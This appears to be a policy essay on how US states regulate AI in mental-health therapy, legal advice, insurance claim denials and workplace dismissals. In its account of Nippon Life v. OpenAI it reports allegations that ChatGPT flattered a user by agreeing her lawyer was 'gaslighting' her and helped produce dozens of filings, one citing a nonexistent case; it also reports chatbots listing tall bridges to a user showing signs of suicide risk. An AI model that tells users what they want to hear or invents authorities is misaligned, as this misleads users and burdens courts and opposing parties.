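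Chatbots can also miss a crisis that a therapist would recognise. Moore and colleagues (2025), in *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers*, gave several models messages suggesting delusions, suicidal thoughts and other serious symptoms. In one, a person who had just lost their job asked which bridges in New York were tallest, and some chatbots simply listed bridges. The models replied inappropriately about a fifth of the time, considerably more often than 16 therapists did. Newer models have replaced those in the study, so the rate is out of date. But such a mistake can be fatal, and it could easily not occur in a trial of a hundred people.

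The most serious allegations concern chatbots not sold as therapy. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine sued OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. Their 16-year-old son had discussed suicide with the chatbot over several months before he took his own life. It is doubtful whether Illinois's act covers general chatbots that do not claim to offer therapy. The makers of Ash, an emotional support app, withdrew it from Illinois and complained that the law did not restrict general chatbots.

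They have a commercial interest, but they identify a weakness in the law. In a 2025 survey of 1,058 Americans aged 12 to 21, McBain and colleagues found that about 13 per cent had asked a chatbot for mental health advice. A ban on products designed for therapy won't stop these conversations, and may move some of them to systems that nobody has tested for the purpose. It does, however, prevent companies from giving a chatbot the authority of a therapist, which might persuade a very ill person to rely on it.

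Whatever the symptom scores show, some people want another person to understand what they have been through, and a convincing imitation would not satisfy them. That is a good reason to make sure they can see a human therapist, but not to deny a chatbot to someone who prefers one or has no other choice. It would support restricting chatbots if insurers and employers began to offer them in place of therapists, but a legislature could address that more directly by requiring insurers and employers to keep paying for human care.

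The trial evidence supports an arrangement between Illinois's ban and an open market. A state could allow a tested chatbot if clinicians read its conversations and step in when necessary, as the Dartmouth researchers did. It could also require new tests when the developer changes the model, and reduce the monitoring only if the results justify it. Illinois would have to amend its act to try this, because the act forbids therapists to let AI communicate therapeutically with a client, even while the therapist is watching.

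## Practising law

Illinois's therapy act names AI, but the state's restrictions on practising law are much older, and judges have to decide whether they apply to software. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) describes two of them. The Attorney Act, from the mid-1800s, bars people without a licence from practising law, and a 1917 act bars corporations from providing legal services. Other states ban the *unauthorised practice of law* in similar terms. These laws implicitly require a human to do the work, because only a person can hold a law licence.

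Some states once let almost anyone practise law. An 1842 law in New Hampshire gave the right to every citizen over 21, and Indiana's constitution of 1851 gave it to every voter. Early restrictions elsewhere mostly limited who could represent others in court. In 1841 the Illinois Supreme Court rejected a brief that an unlicensed agent had signed, reasoning that the licensing rule protected litigants from the "unskillfulness of pretenders". Later in the century legal work spread from the courtroom to contracts and other paperwork, and corporations began to compete with lawyers for this work.

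Modern definitions also cover paperwork. In Texas, practising law includes giving advice or preparing a will, according to the House Research Organization's *Exemptions for legal self-help materials from law practice definition* (1999), a briefing for the state's legislators. New York's courts include any legal advice "directed to particular clients", as the Second Circuit explains in *Upsolve, Inc. v. James* (2025). In New York, the attorney general can sue offenders, and a court can hold them in contempt. In Texas, a committee appointed by the state supreme court enforces the ban. In the 1990s it had six lawyers and three lay members, according to Quimbee's *Unauthorized Practice of Law Committee v. Parsons Technology, Inc*. Individuals may represent themselves everywhere, so the bans restrict only those who help them.

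### A tenant facing eviction

Anyone may publish general information about the law. The restriction begins when someone applies the law to a particular person's situation, which can be a small step. Before a landlord in New York can sue for unpaid rent, he must demand it in writing and give the tenant at least 14 days to pay or leave. A charity can print this rule on a leaflet. But suppose a tenant received the demand on 1 March and her landlord sued on 11 March. A neighbour who reads the demand and the court papers and tells her to defend the case because she had only ten days has given legal advice, which requires a licence.

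The neighbour is right that the notice was too short, and had to do little more than subtract one date from another to work that out. But a landlord who loses because of a short notice can usually serve a new one and sue again, so the defence may only gain the tenant a few weeks. Whether it is worth raising depends on whether she can find the money she owes in that time, whether defects in the flat reduce that amount, and whether the landlord would settle. A lawyer should ask about all of this, and the neighbour may not know to. The tenant is also more likely to rely on advice about her own case than on a leaflet she knows is general.

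A chatbot can easily cross the line from legal information into legal advice. A tenant might first ask how much notice a landlord must give, then photograph her papers and ask what to do. The first answer is information, but the second would be legal advice if a person gave it. To stay clear of the ban on unlicensed practice, a developer would have to make the chatbot refuse the second question, which is the one the tenant most needs answered.

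### Quicken Family Lawyer and LegalZoom

In January 1999 a federal judge in Texas held that Quicken Family Lawyer, a program that helped people complete wills and other forms, was practising law. The judge barred its publisher, Parsons Technology, from selling it in Texas.

Texas legislators were already considering a bill to exempt such products. Its supporters pointed out that nobody had documented a consumer complaint about self-help legal materials, while complaints against licensed lawyers were common. Opponents objected to "cyber lawyers", interactive videos in which an actor or a real lawyer questioned the user and gave an opinion. They also argued that a person misled by a program cannot go to the courts or the state bar for a remedy, as the client of an incompetent lawyer can. This second argument was stronger because it did not depend on the software being bad.

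The legislature passed the exemption within months. Practising law in Texas no longer includes selling software that states "clearly and conspicuously" that it is no substitute for an attorney's advice. An earlier draft had required only a notice that no Texas lawyer had prepared the product. In June 1999 the Fifth Circuit quoted the new wording and lifted the ban on Family Lawyer in *Unauthorized Practice of Law Committee v. Parsons Technology Inc*. The exemption extends to "similar products", so there is a good argument that a chatbot displaying this notice is legal in Texas, even when it advises our tenant.

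Missouri had no such exemption when customers there sued LegalZoom, a company that sells legal documents online. Laughrey (2011) describes the service in *Janson v. LegalZoom.com, Inc*. A customer who wanted a will answered a series of questions, and the software skipped those that earlier answers had made irrelevant. It then put the answers into a template that lawyers from outside Missouri had written. Employees checked the answers for spelling and consistency and later corrected the layout. Todd Janson paid $121.95 for his will. Missouri law allows customers of an unlicensed legal business to sue for three times what they paid.

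Judge Nanette Laughrey refused to dismiss most of the claims against LegalZoom. Missouri's courts had allowed a company to sell do-it-yourself divorce kits, because the buyer of a kit chooses the provisions and fills in the blanks. LegalZoom's advertisements promised that once customers had answered a few questions, "LegalZoom takes over". Laughrey held that this was a service, and that it went beyond self-help because LegalZoom's human employees checked the documents and one of them had programmed the software to apply Missouri law. LegalZoom won only on patent and trademark applications, where federal law lets some non-lawyers practise. It later settled and continued to sell documents in Missouri.

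The ruling quoted the Missouri Supreme Court's view that the ban exists to protect the public, not to shield lawyers from competition. Yet the plaintiffs had never argued that any of LegalZoom's documents were defective. Hadfield (2011), in *Gillian Hadfield on Evidence-based Regulation for Law*, criticised the court for declaring a "clear risk" to the public from employees who did little more than program the computer and catch spelling errors. Missouri lets estate agents fill in standard forms for their clients if they do not charge separately. The quality of the work does not easily explain this distinction, because charging a fee does not make a form less accurate.

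Because Laughrey relied on the employees' role, the opinion also left a chatbot's legal position unclear. A company could remove the people who check spelling, which would make the service worse but might make it more lawful. No one at a company that develops a large language model selects clauses of Missouri law for a will, as LegalZoom's programmer did. But the opinion also held that using a computer does not change the essence of the transaction. It compared LegalZoom's software to a lawyer who asks a client questions and then writes the document, and that comparison fits a chatbot even better.

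### Work that a machine could do

Four years later an appeals court came close to the opposite view, in a dispute about overtime pay. David Lola, a lawyer, spent 15 months reviewing documents for the law firm Skadden, working up to 55 hours a week at $25 an hour. Federal law entitles most employees to extra pay after 40 hours but excludes lawyers who are practising law. Lola argued that he wasn't practising law. He looked for search terms the firm had given him, sorted the documents into categories it had chosen, and sometimes blacked out passages as it instructed.

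Judge Rosemary Pooler's opinion in *Lola v. Skadden, Arps, Slate, Meagher & Flom* (Pooler, 2015) allowed Lola's claim to go ahead. She interpreted North Carolina law, which applied because Lola worked there, to mean that practising law requires at least some independent legal judgment, and found that several other states had the same requirement. The case became famous for the sentence, quoted by Courthouse News, that a person whose work a machine could do entirely "cannot be said to engage in the practice of law". Lola and the firm had agreed on this point at the hearing, so the court did not have to decide it.

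If that sentence were the rule, the ban would shrink every time software improved. Simon, Lindsay and colleagues (2018) expected this in *Lola v. Skadden and the Automation of the Legal Profession*, and warned that tasks that no longer count as legal practice may also escape the profession's ethical rules. In 2015 the sentence covered sorting documents. Today's models can draft a contract or answer an eviction claim, so it would cover much of what junior lawyers do. A neighbour could then advise our tenant without a licence or any skill, because a chatbot could have given the tenant the same advice.

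That result is absurd enough to suggest a narrower reading. In 2015, it was fair to assume that a task a machine could do took no judgment. That assumption no longer holds, because software now does work that would require judgment from a person. The better test, which Pooler took from state law, is whether the task calls for legal judgment. Under that test, advising the tenant is still legal practice. But this shows only that the ban applies to the task, and gives no reason to keep the ban once a machine does the task well.

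### The lawsuit against OpenAI

*Nippon Life v. OpenAI*, a case pending in federal court in Illinois, may show how judges apply the old statutes to a chatbot. According to Kalish, the insurer Nippon Life alleges that Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim in January 2024 and later wanted to reopen it. Her lawyer told her that the release she had signed prevented this. She gave the correspondence to ChatGPT and asked whether the lawyer had been "gaslighting" her, and it said that he had. She dismissed her lawyers and pursued two lawsuits, using ChatGPT to write more than 60 filings. One of the filings cited a case that did not exist.

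Nippon wants OpenAI held liable for unauthorised practice and for helping Dela Torre abuse the courts. Nippon relied on the statute about unlicensed individuals, although the 1917 act on corporations seems to fit better. OpenAI replies that ChatGPT is a tool that improves access to justice, and that a system that predicts words has neither the knowledge nor the intent that some of the claims require. Nippon answers that a company is responsible for its tools. It also argues that OpenAI attributes purposes to its systems when convenient, citing a security incident report in which the company described AI agents as "hyperfocused" on a goal.

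Whether ChatGPT has intentions matters for the claims about abetting, but should matter less for unauthorised practice, since LegalZoom's software had no intentions either. It matters more that the alleged harm fell on Nippon, which had to answer all those filings. Dela Torre had a competent lawyer who gave her correct advice, so she did not turn to ChatGPT for lack of other help. If the allegations are true, ChatGPT gave her the answers she wanted, and her opponent and the court bore much of the burden.

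### Legal advice as free speech

The First Amendment limits how far states can restrict speech, and some people without licences have used it to challenge the bans. The most important case comes from New York, where debt collection accounts for about a quarter of all lawsuits in state courts. Between 70 and 90 per cent of the people sued never respond, so they lose automatically, even when they do not owe the money. The state offers a one-page tick-box form, but it uses terms such as "laches" and "unconscionable".

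Upsolve, a non-profit, wanted to train volunteers to give people free help with the form. One volunteer was John Udo-Okon, a South Bronx pastor whose parishioners often asked him about such cases. Everyone agreed that this would break New York law. In 2022 a judge blocked the state from enforcing the ban against them. The judge applied *strict scrutiny*, which requires a restriction to be narrowly tailored to a compelling state interest.

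The Second Circuit lifted that order in September 2025. It agreed that the volunteers' advice was speech, but held that the ban had to pass only *intermediate scrutiny* because it applies regardless of what the advice says or whether the adviser is helping a creditor or a debtor. Under this easier test, the state must show that the law advances an important interest without restricting substantially more speech than necessary. The judges did not decide whether drafting court documents also counts as speech, which matters for chatbots because they draft documents as well as give advice.

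Upsolve then lost in the trial court on 6 March 2026. Judge Lewis Kaplan relied on how much the ban still allows. Upsolve could publish its whole training guide, including advice on when to tick each box, but could not tell a particular person which boxes to tick. Kaplan accepted that a short course for volunteers might protect people adequately, but held that under intermediate scrutiny this choice belonged to the legislature. He also thought it irrelevant whether Upsolve's own volunteers would give good advice, because the law had to be judged by people offering such help in general. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Upholds New York's Limits on Unauthorized Practice of Law* (2026) presents his reasoning at length.

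A company with an excellent legal chatbot would face the same obstacle. Under Kaplan's approach, evidence that one adviser is reliable does not help that adviser in court, whereas Aurora could win an exemption under the equivalence test for trucks with evidence about its own equipment.

After Kaplan's ruling, McNamara and Sanz (2026), in *Supplemental Brief of Petitioners*, asked the Supreme Court to set aside the Second Circuit's decision so that Upsolve could bring a new appeal against the final judgment. The justices declined to hear the case on 30 March (Bloomberg Law, *Supreme Court Declines to Hear Debt Group's Free Speech Suit*, 2026). They did not endorse the ban by doing so, and Upsolve has appealed to the Second Circuit again. Berry and Greenberg (2026) support Upsolve in *Upsolve v. James*, a brief for the Cato Institute. The Manhattan Institute also supports Upsolve, arguing in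 its *Amicus Brief* that New York has too few lawyers to help everyone with the form.

Michael Jones, the photographer in the North Carolina drone case that Rinehart describes, also lost. In 2024 the Fourth Circuit upheld the surveyors' licensing law, also under intermediate scrutiny, but it treated the law as a regulation of professional conduct that affected speech only incidentally.

A Supreme Court decision of 31 March 2026 may weaken that route. *Chiles v. Salazar* concerned a Colorado law that forbids licensed counsellors to practise "conversion therapy" with minors. The question was whether such a law regulates conduct or violates free speech (Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Round Up* (2026)). The justices voted eight to one to reverse a ruling for the state (NAAG's *Supreme Court Report, Volume 33, Issue 10* (2026)). States may now find it harder to argue that a professional's words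 are conduct. But Colorado had forbidden one kind of counselling, whereas New York requires a licence for all legal advice, so the decision does not obviously help Upsolve.

### What the client gets from a licence

A law licence certifies an adviser's training and character, and it also gives the adviser duties to our tenant that last as long as her case. Her lawyer may not represent the landlord at the same time and must keep what she says confidential. If the lawyer misses a deadline, the tenant can sue for malpractice or file a disciplinary complaint.

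A chatbot offers little of this. Pasquale (2019), in *A Rule of Persons, Not Machines*, warns that legal software can mislead people about their rights while its terms of service prevent them from claiming compensation. Confidentiality is also weak. In February 2026 the federal judge Jed Rakoff ruled that a criminal defendant's exchanges with Anthropic's chatbot Claude were not privileged, so prosecutors could use them. If the tenant told a chatbot that she had sublet the flat against the terms of her lease, her landlord might be able to obtain the conversation. Better models will not solve these problems, because they do not depend on the quality of the advice. Legislators could solve them without requiring a human lawyer, by forbidding such terms of service and extending a form of privilege to conversations with legal software.

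Lawyers owe duties to the court that protect people other than their clients. A lawyer may not make a false statement to a judge or file a baseless claim, and risks their career by doing so. This is the best argument for requiring a human lawyer in cases like Nippon's, because Dela Torre would have had trouble finding one willing to sign 60 such filings. However, litigants who represent themselves must also have some basis for what they file, and judges can fine them or restrict further filings if they don't. A licence also doesn't guarantee care. Courts have repeatedly punished lawyers for citing cases that AI invented, and California added limits on attorneys' use of AI in 2026.

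Pasquale's deeper objection would apply however accurate the software became. He argues that a legitimate legal order needs reasons expressed in language by a responsible person, and that software should therefore assist lawyers without replacing them. This is persuasive for officials who use power over people, such as the judge who will decide the eviction, but less persuasive for the tenant's adviser, who has no power over her. Pasquale accepts that a chatbot may help someone obtain a fishing licence, and praises an app that helps people in Maryland to seal old criminal records. He would not extend this to legally more complex questions, but that limit depends on how well software handles them, so it is an outcome justification.

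### Whom licensing protects

Critics think the rules on who can practise law mainly benefit lawyers. In Marketplace's *AI pressures professions to accept artificial expertise* (2025), Rebecca Haw Allensworth, a law professor who wrote a book on licensing boards, argues that boards consist mostly of members of the profession, who know their own work but not the effects of regulating it. She watched Tennessee's board for alarm installers pursue a programmer whose software recognised faces at school and hospital entrances. The board decided this was close enough to installing an alarm to require a licence. Getting one would have taken him months, and competitors overtook him. Allensworth thinks lawyers are genuinely concerned about bad advice but also have a financial interest in preventing cheap contracts.

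History supports her on both points. Carollo, Hicks and colleagues (2025), in *The Origins and Evolution of Occupational Licensing in the United States*, traced when each state began to license each of more than 250 occupations between 1870 and 2020. States were more likely to license work in which errors have serious consequences for customers, and tended to do so earlier. But they also licensed occupations that faced more competition from immigrants. In nine large occupations, the founding of a professional association in a state raised the probability of regulation by more than 20 percentage points within five years. States seldom repealed licensing requirements.

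A rule can protect the public even if its supporters wanted less competition, so its effects matter more than its origins. Studies of other occupations give mixed results on quality and fairly consistent ones on price:

- Kleiner and Kudrle, in *Does Regulation Affect Economic Outcomes?* (2000), compared the teeth of new Air Force recruits from different states. Stricter licensing of dentists had raised prices without improving the recruits' dental health.
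- Anderson and colleagues, in *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (2020), found that when states began to license midwives in the early twentieth century, deaths of mothers fell by roughly 7 per cent.
- Farronato and colleagues, in *Consumer Protection in an Online World*, studied people who hired tradesmen through a website. Stricter licensing went with less competition and higher prices, but customers were no more satisfied.

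The evidence on midwives matters most here because it shows that licensing can save lives where untrained practitioners are common and customers cannot judge them. Dentistry was already licensed, so the dental comparison measures the effect of making a licence stricter rather than of requiring one. Customer ratings are a poor measure of the quality of legal work, because a tenant, for example, may never find out that she had a defence.

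Rozema's *Does the Bar Exam Protect the Public?* (2021) studied several states that admitted local law graduates without an examination until the 1980s. During the first ten years of their careers, lawyers who had not taken the examination were publicly disciplined about as often as those who had, and somewhat more often after that. In England and Wales, non-lawyers may give most kinds of legal advice. *Contesting Professionalism* (2003), by Moorhead, Sherr and Paterson, compared them with solicitors doing the same publicly funded work. It found that the non-lawyers' work was generally better, but they spent longer on each case and so cost more. Specialising in one kind of problem seemed to matter more than being a lawyer.

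This is good evidence that trained people without a law degree can do narrow legal work well. It doesn't show that anyone can, because the English advisers worked for agencies that had to meet the funder's standards. Federal law allows patent agents to practise, but they must also pass an examination. Upsolve's plan, with one form, a reviewed guide and compulsory training, looks much more like these arrangements than an open market.

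The ban harms people who get no legal help. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid, estimated in 2022 that low-income Americans received no help or not enough for 92 per cent of their substantial civil legal problems. Most of them have no alternative to an unlicensed adviser. Even so, people who work with poor clients disagree about the ban. According to Public Citizen's *Second Circuit Vacates Preliminary Injunction Against Application of Unlawful Practice Law*, legal aid organisations and consumer advocates supported New York against Upsolve, while the NAACP, the civil rights organisation, supported Upsolve. Legal aid lawyers should be taken seriously because they meet the victims of people who charge for worthless help, although they are also members of the profession.

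### How good AI's legal advice is

People without lawyers are already using AI. Kalish cites two studies that found signs of AI writing in more than 18 per cent of filings by people representing themselves, a share that has risen every year since ChatGPT's release. AI-writing detectors make mistakes, and the figure does not measure the quality of the filings.

Most tests of quality have concerned research for lawyers. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh and colleagues, 2025) found that specialised research tools from 2024 gave false or unsupported answers to between 17 and 33 per cent of questions. In October 2025 the testing company Vals AI reported that four AI products scored 74 to 78 per cent on American legal research questions, while lawyers working without AI scored 69 per cent. Models have improved a good deal since, so on a clearly stated question of law the tenant might now do better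 with a chatbot than with an average lawyer.

However, she may not be able to state her question clearly. This mattered in a medical experiment in which Bean and colleagues gave about 1,300 members of the British public descriptions of medical problems. The models, which are now old, identified a relevant condition in about 95 per cent of cases when given the full description, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 35 per cent. These users left out important facts or overlooked good suggestions. Newer models generate better questions, and a tenant can photograph her papers instead of describing them, but she still has to mention relevant facts such as the broken boiler.

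Advice alone may also not be enough. Greiner and colleagues randomly offered tenants in a Massachusetts district court either a lawyer for the whole case or only help with their forms and instruction on how to represent themselves. About two-thirds of the tenants offered full representation kept their homes, compared with about one-third of the others. A second trial, in a specialised housing court, found no clear difference. Good advice may be enough where judges and staff are used to tenants without lawyers, but elsewhere a tenant may need someone who can speak in court or negotiate with the landlord's lawyer. Legislators would learn more from a trial that randomly offered tenants a chatbot than from another examination score.

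### Experiments and proposals

Several states now allow trained people without law degrees to give limited legal advice. South Carolina's supreme court approved a three-year pilot in 2024 in which volunteers trained by the NAACP advise tenants on how to respond to an eviction notice, which is almost exactly what the neighbour in New York is forbidden to do. Utah's supreme court has run a sandbox since 2020 in which approved companies may provide legal services through non-lawyers or software, on condition that they report complaints of harm. Washington's supreme court authorised a similar pilot at the end of 2024. These programmes produce the evidence missing from the free-speech cases, because the courts in charge can see how particular advisers perform. The courts can also stop the ones who do badly.

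A 2025 New York Senate bill would make a chatbot's owner liable for damage caused by substantive advice that would count as unauthorised practice if a person gave it, in law and several other licensed professions. Telling users that they are talking to a machine would not be a defence. A tenant harmed by such advice could sue the owner. But the bill would attach liability to the advice because no licensed person gave it, so a developer's safest response would be to refuse to advise tenants at all.

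In *Licensing questions when AI provides "professional advice"* (August 2026), CLEAR, an association of licensing regulators, summarises a proposal that would avoid this. The proposal is to regulate the organisations that develop or deploy AI for professional advice. They would have to test its accuracy, disclose its limits, identify conflicts of interest, keep records and pay for harm they could have foreseen. Most of these duties match something the tenant would get from a lawyer. But the proposal also calls for human oversight, and if that means a lawyer must review every answer, most of the people who now go without legal advice still won't be able to afford it.

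Federal consumer law already enforces part of this list. DoNotPay, which had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer", agreed to pay $193,000 after the Federal Trade Commission accused it of never testing whether its service performed as well as a human lawyer. The commission made the order final in February 2025. It had to decide only whether the company had evidence for its claims to customers, not whether the software was practising law.

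## Refusing insurance claims and dismissing workers in the United States

Some newer state laws restrict software only when a decision goes against someone, whereas New York's ban on unlicensed legal advice applies whether the advice helps or harms the person who receives it. In Washington State, a health insurer may let software approve a request for surgery, but only a licensed clinician may refuse one. California has adopted a rule for employers that covers discipline and dismissal but not hiring or promotion.

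### How Cigna's doctors denied claims

Many states already required a company doctor to review a claim before an insurer denied it on medical grounds. In 2023 ProPublica reported how this worked at Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers. A system called PXDX marked a claim for denial if the test or treatment was not on Cigna's list of those accepted for the patient's diagnosis. Cigna's doctors then signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. Over two months in 2022 they denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

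One of the letters went to Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland. Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that had confirmed he lacked vitamin D. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, which would have been hard to document without a test. He won only when an outside doctor reviewed the case, seven months after the test. Few patients appeal. Cigna expected about 5 per cent to appeal a PXDX denial, and PBS News Hour cites federal data from 2021 in which patients appealed about 0.2 per cent of 49 million denials.

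Each letter carried a doctor's signature, so Cigna had formally met the human requirement even though no doctor had considered the case. Some Cigna executives doubted that this was legal, but the company's lawyers approved it. Maryland's insurance regulator told ProPublica that doctors who rubber-stamped the software's output would find it difficult to comply with state law. By then the system had been running for more than a decade. A signature doesn't show how long a doctor spent on a claim, and this became known only because reporters obtained Cigna's internal records.

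Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete, and said PXDX was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings. One of its own presentations suggests otherwise. In 2014 Cigna was paying every claim for one nerve test without review. It expected that adding the test to PXDX would lead it to deny more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million.

PXDX was little more than a matching list, but a later dispute involved an algorithm that made predictions. In November 2023 the families of two dead patients sued UnitedHealth, alleging that it used the algorithm's estimates of how long patients would need nursing care to cut off payment too early. They claimed that more than 90 per cent of appeals succeeded. UnitedHealth replied that the tool did not make coverage decisions. The 90 per cent figure can't be treated as the error rate for all denials, because few patients appeal and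 those with strong cases are probably more likely to do so.

### Three laws on denials

California legislated first, with Senate Bill 1120 of 2024. Texas followed in 2025 and Washington in 2026.

| Law | Operative words | What software may still do |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 1120 | Software may not "deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity | Analyse requests and, on the usual reading, approve them |
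| Texas, SB 815 | No automated system may "make, wholly or partly, an adverse determination" | Approve requests, give administrative support, detect fraud |
| Washington, SB 5395 | AI may not be "the sole means" of denying, delaying or modifying care | Process requests and approve them under certain conditions |

As introduced, the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 815* would have barred insurers only from using an algorithm as the "sole basis" of a denial. A later draft forbade them to use software "in any way" to suggest or assist in one. The enacted law uses the wording in the table. Because legislators removed the words about suggesting and assisting, an insurer could now argue that software which recommends a denial does not partly "make" it. The Texas Medical Association's *2025 Legislative Wrap-Up* interprets the law as requiring a qualified human to make the determination, but this doesn't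 settle whether that person may start from the software's recommendation.

The phrase "the sole means" in Washington's law would not have stopped Cigna, because its doctors signed every denial. The useful part of the law is a separate duty. According to National Law Review, the human reviewer must evaluate the specific clinical issues in the request. California likewise requires the clinician to consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances, which nobody can do in 1.2 seconds. But Washington's law concerns *prior authorisation*, in which an insurer decides before treatment whether to pay, so it probably would not cover a bill like van Terheyden's, which arrived after the test.

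These duties still depend on someone checking that insurers comply. Texas lets its insurance commissioner inspect an insurer's use of automated systems at any time, which could expose batch signing without a leak. From January 2027, Utah insurers must publish their approval and denial statistics and base denials on a reviewer's independent medical judgment, according to RISE's *AI health insurance laws*. State laws generally do not apply to health plans in which the employer pays workers' medical bills itself and hires an insurer only to process the claims, because a federal statute overrides state insurance rules for such plans. Most Americans with insurance through work are in one of these plans.

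### Why restrict only denials

Washington Senate Democrats' *Orwall bill to improve prior authorization transparency signed into law* (2026) quotes the bill's sponsor, Senator Tina Orwall, as saying that only physicians should deny care "because they've taken an oath to do no harm". Cigna's medical directors were physicians too, so the oath is a weak safeguard.

A better argument is that an insurer has less reason to correct software that wrongly denies claims than software that wrongly pays them. Wrong payments lose the insurer money, but wrong denials save it money, and it will seldom hear from the patients. A denial also overrules a clinician who has already decided that the patient needs the treatment. More accurate software would not remove the insurer's incentive to deny claims, because the insurer decides how strict to make it. Requiring a doctor does not remove that incentive either,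 because the insurer employs the doctors who sign the denials, whereas the reviewer who helped van Terheyden came from outside.

The argument is weaker where a wrong approval does harm. If software approves unnecessary spinal surgery, the patient bears the risks, and a surgeon paid for each operation may not be the best judge of whether it was needed. Alan Muney, the former paediatrician who developed PXDX, told ProPublica that it was designed to catch care that was unneeded or even harmful. That is a poor defence of PXDX, whose reviews took place after treatment, as Cigna itself pointed out. It is a better defence of prior authorisation, where a denial can still prevent the harm. A legislature that took this seriously would also require a clinician to review some approvals, at least for risky procedures.

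Wrong approvals also cost money. Cigna expected to save about $135 per denied claim for the nerve test, while former executives said that an ordinary denial, screened by a nurse and reviewed by a doctor, could cost a few hundred dollars to process. An insurer that has to do a real review will therefore pay most small claims, whether or not the patient needed the test. Paying for the nerve test would cost each of Cigna's 18 million members about 13 cents a year, which seems a reasonable price to avoid fighting over a bill. The total across all such tests would be larger, and Muney believes that PXDX has saved billions of dollars.

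### The No Robo Bosses Act

Amazon had a similar dispute over dismissals. In a 2018 letter to federal labour officials about a worker dismissed from a Baltimore warehouse, an Amazon lawyer wrote that the company's system tracks each worker's productivity and generates warnings and terminations "without input from supervisors". The Verge published the letter, and SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026) quotes it. Amazon denied that the system dismissed anyone automatically and said that supervisors could override it. Both statements could be true if supervisors had that power but rarely used it.

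California's legislature passed SB 7, a bill on such systems, in 2025, but Governor Newsom vetoed it that October. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026) quotes his veto message. He objected that the bill imposed "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses using "even the most innocuous tools" and stopped employers from relying mainly on customer ratings, which can help them reward good workers.

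Senator Jerry McNerney introduced a narrower bill, SB 947, in 2026. It dropped the ban on customer ratings and the requirements that employers tell workers about the software in advance and notify job applicants. Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reports that the California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored the bill and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it. Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) says no other state bans employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss people.

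The bill became weaker as it moved through the legislature. In June it still covered independent contractors and the "deactivation" of their accounts, which is how a ride-hailing company dismisses a driver. Successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that legislators later replaced "worker" with "employee" and dropped deactivation. They had already removed a worker's right to sue. Uber and Lyft were among the bill's opponents.

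### One dismissal under the act

GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) reproduces the final text of the act. Suppose a warehouse's software records how long each worker's scanner is idle, and recommends dismissing a packer whose scanner was idle for 95 minutes in one week. The software counts as an automated decision system under the act because it turns data into a simple output, such as a score or recommendation, that helps or replaces a manager's judgement.

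If the system dismisses a worker with no human involvement, the employer has relied "solely" on it and broken the law. If a manager acts mainly because of the system's recommendation, the employer has relied on it "primarily" and must direct a human to corroborate the decision. Fisher Phillips' *California Set to Restrict AI Use in the Workplace* complained that nobody could tell where "primarily" became "solely" in the vetoed bill, and the new act defines neither word. The European Union's rule on automated decisions also depends on the meaning of "solely".

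The reviewer then has to find support for the recommendation. Suppose the conveyor belt had broken down for an hour. A reviewer who asked the packer's supervisor would learn this and conclude that the recommendation was misleading, and the employer could not use it. But the act also lets the reviewer corroborate the recommendation with the data that produced it, so the reviewer could instead open the scanner log, see 95 idle minutes and confirm the dismissal.

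The June 2026 version would have required "an independent investigation", which would almost certainly have meant more than rereading the same log. Under the final act, the reviewer may use personnel files, managers' evaluations and witness interviews, but doesn't have to. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) tells employers that the reviewer will need to go through these sources, which is sensible advice but stricter than the act.

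When the employer dismisses the packer, it must give her a separate notice in plain language, stating that it relied primarily on software and that a human corroborated the output, and naming someone she can contact. If she asks, the employer must describe the data about her that the software used. She could then explain about the conveyor belt, though the act gives her no right of appeal. Her best hope is to persuade the state's Labor Commissioner or a public prosecutor to act. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, but the commissioner or prosecutor can also sue for an injunction and damages.

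If they take up her case, the employer may have to prove that it did not rely primarily on the software or that it followed the rules. This provision is valuable because the employer has the records. However, it applies only after someone shows that the employer used software for a "disciplinary or deactivation decision", wording that seems to be left over from the earlier drafts. An employer could argue that an ordinary dismissal is neither.

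California employers can generally dismiss people without giving a reason, and the act does not change that. The manager could dismiss the packer on a vague, uncorroborated impression that she was lazy. The act therefore regulates the score more strictly than the manager's hunch, which may seem odd, and the Chamber of Commerce's coalition argued that the bill would discourage tools that could reduce bias. The best reply is that hundreds of people can lose their jobs because of one badly designed score, while a manager's prejudice affects only the manager's own staff.

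### Four kinds of wording

Khan (2026), in *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age*, sorts American human-in-the-loop laws and bills into four types. The table lists them from the least demanding to the type that bans software from a task entirely.

| Khan's type | What the wording demands | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Simple human review | A person takes some part in the decision | Virginia's 2025 law requiring "human involvement" in critical criminal justice decisions |
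| Worker-in-command | The worker may reject, change or override the output | A federal bill that would let healthcare workers override software that advises on treatment |
| Enhancing the weight of worker evaluation | The reviewer gathers evidence beyond the output | A Washington bill requiring an independent investigation before a school disciplines a pupil because of a score |
| Protecting essential functions | Software may not do the task | Texas's SB 815, and an Illinois bill that lists nursing tasks |

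Khan placed SB 947 with the laws that give more weight to human evaluation. That was right in early August, but the final text is closer to simple review because it lets the reviewer rely on the software's own data. Khan warns that simple review can leave people with less protection than before. Some bills excuse a business from disclosing its use of AI if a person has reviewed the result, so a glance at a document is enough to avoid disclosure.

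Requiring a person to do a task excludes software but does not ensure that the person does it carefully. A Texas doctor, for example, could deny a claim in a second without using an algorithm. Washington's insurance law combines two of Khan's types, because it reserves denials for clinicians and specifies what they must evaluate. The requirement about what to evaluate matters more for the problem at Cigna.

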